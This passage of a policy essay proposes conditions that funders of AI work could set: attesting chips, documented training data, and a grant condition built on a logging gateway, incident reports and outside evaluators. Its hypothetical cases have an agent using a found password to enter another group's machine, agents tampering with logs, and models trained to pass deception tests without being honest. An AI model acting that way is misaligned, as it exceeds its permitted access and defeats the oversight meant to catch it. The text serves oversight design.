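Buyers may also fear that a chip which identifies its software could let the manufacturer or a foreign government spy on them or switch the chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks of this kind, and Nvidia answered that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. A tender can reduce this fear by requiring that the cluster's owner choose the verifier and that nobody be able to disable a chip remotely.

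### Documented and tiered training data

Funders could require recipients of funding to list their training data, which would help investigators find out why a model can do something dangerous. The list would include each file's source, digital fingerprint and risk tier. For biological data, recipients could use tiers like the Biosecurity Data Levels. Hazardous files would stay in a secure system that records every use.

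A funder can easily check that the listed files exist and match their fingerprints, but checking that the recipient used nothing else is much harder. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud described ways for a developer to convince an inspector that particular data produced a model, for example by rerunning parts of the training. These methods can miss a small amount of extra data, and a small amount of data about a virus may be enough to matter. Attestation would help if the approved program refused to read unlisted files.

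Keeping the list of training data takes little work if a group starts before training, but reconstructing it afterwards takes a lot. Developers object that a detailed list would reveal trade secrets and invite copyright claims. The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but outsiders can't tell from a summary whether a particular file was included. A funder could see the full list in confidence and publish only a summary. The list should also name any model that generated training data, because a model can learn from the answers of another model that was trained on the restricted files.

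### Which of them would outlast the funding

Earlier technologies suggest that a requirement lasts better if a working version exists, the funder has leverage when people choose, outsiders want the product, and the property needs little upkeep.

| | Working version in 2026? | Leverage | Do outsiders want it? | Little upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | For small components | Good over grant holders | Some do, for security | No, changes need new proofs |
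| Evaluator access | Yes, in pilots | Weak over leading companies | Governments and researchers do, companies only partly | No |
| Agent records | Yes | Good over users of public computers | Yes, firms want to know what their agents did | Mostly, since software writes them |
| Attesting chips | For loaded software, not whole training runs | Moderate, through large tenders | Yes, to protect confidential data | Mostly, for the life of the chip |
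| Documented data | Lists exist, but nobody can fully check them | Good over grant holders | Buyers and copyright owners do | No, each data set adds work |

Agent records and attesting chips are the most likely to last. Customers who buy attestation to keep their data private may get chips that can also support safety checks, much as utilities that wanted a reliable reactor got the Navy's compact core. Evaluator access is the least likely to last without a law or steady public funding, because a company can end it when an agreement expires. It may still be worth requiring for the information it provides now.

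### A condition for a public computing grant

How might a funder put several of these requirements together? Suppose a national computing programme gives a university group 400,000 chip-hours, worth about £800,000, to train agents that repair open-source software. The agents will run programs and download files, so they could do some damage. The grant agreement might include this condition:

1. Before training, the group gives the programme a list of its training data, with a fingerprint and a tier for each file.
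2. The agents can act outside their own workspace only through a gateway run by the computing centre. The gateway logs every action and sends the programme a fingerprint of the log every hour.
3. The group reports an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. An incident means that an agent gained access it did not have permission to use, interfered with the log or another safeguard, or caused harm outside the cluster.
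4. An evaluator chosen and paid by the programme may examine the model, the data list and the logs for four weeks, and publishes a report. The group can have personal data removed, and can delay details of a security flaw for up to 90 days. It can't veto the report.

The computing centre checks the fingerprints automatically. The fingerprints go to the programme because the university may also run the computing centre. The evaluator examines the incidents and a random sample of runs, and programme staff decide whether the group has breached the condition. Appeals go to a panel with no members from the programme or the university.

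Suppose an agent finds a password in a file on 12 March and uses it to log in to another group's machine. A student notices at 10:00 the next day, so the group has until 10:00 on 16 March to report it. If the group reports it by then, it has complied with the condition, even though the agent misbehaved. If the student's supervisor has someone at the computing centre delete the log entry, the rest of the log will no longer match the fingerprints the programme already holds.

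| What happens | Is it a breach? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent causes an incident and the group reports it in time | No | The group fixes the cause before repeating that kind of run |
| The group reports late, but without hiding anything | Yes, a minor one | A written warning, and a pause in new runs after the second |
| Someone in the group alters the log, bypasses the gateway or conceals an incident | Yes, a serious one | The programme withdraws the remaining computing time and publishes its decision |
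| The evaluator criticises the model | No | The report appears, with a reply from the group if it wants one |

The evaluator should also search all the logs automatically for warning signs, such as failed logins or attempts to reach forbidden addresses, because random checks alone would often miss rare incidents. If the group carried out 2,000 runs and 100 of them contained an unreported incident, a random sample of 60 runs would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. With only 10 such runs, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

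Two evaluators working for four weeks at £800 a day each would cost £32,000, or 4 percent of the grant. That is affordable for a project of this size but not for a small one. The programme could exempt projects whose agents can't act outside an isolated workspace, so a group studying protein folding would only have to list its data.

The programme would review the condition after 12 months or 20 grants, whichever came first. It would count how many incidents the groups reported, how many only the evaluators found, and how many hours compliance took. If the evaluators alone found most incidents, the reporting rule would not be working. The condition would expire after three years unless the programme renewed it. Except for urgent security fixes, each group would keep the version in force when it received its grant, because Orange Book manufacturers suffered badly when interpretations changed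 during product design.

A condition like this would not bind the leading companies, which don't need publicly funded computers. But if the programme gave away its gateway software, other laboratories and firms might adopt it because they too want to know what their agents have done. TCP/IP spread in roughly this way with Berkeley Unix.

### The risk of acting too early or too late

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit the largest risks. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She still sees a valuable role for outside evaluators, but fears that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" suggests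 the science is further along than it is.

Her concern applies most to pass marks. Suppose that in 2027 a funder requires models to score 95 percent on a particular test for deception. Developers then train their models towards that test, and by 2029 a high score may be weak evidence of honesty. Officials might keep the requirement anyway because hundreds of contracts refer to it. The Orange Book's fixed classes had a similar problem, and federal agencies had to buy OSI products before anyone had finished the protocols.

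Delaying these requirements also has risks. A government that orders a cluster without attestation in 2027 may have to use chips that lack it until about 2032. Logs that nobody kept in 2027 can't be recovered after an incident in 2028. Internet engineers are still adding security to systems that spread without it. AI is also moving faster than standards bodies usually do. Sixteen years passed between the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, whereas METR was debating in November 2026 whether models from that July had crossed a warning threshold.

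Funders should require evidence now and be slow to set pass marks for properties that nobody can yet measure. If a logging rule proves unnecessary, the funder can let it lapse and will have wasted a few percent of some grants. But a bad pass mark can steer research in the wrong direction for years. Evidence rules can also cause lock-in, because many programs may come to depend on one log format. The format should therefore allow new fields, unlike the Internet's fixed-length addresses, which left no room for expansion.

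Funders can set a pass mark now where behavioural tests are adequate. For example, a city buying a chatbot for building permits can require it to correctly answer at least 95 percent of a set of new questions about appeals, and can replace the questions every year.
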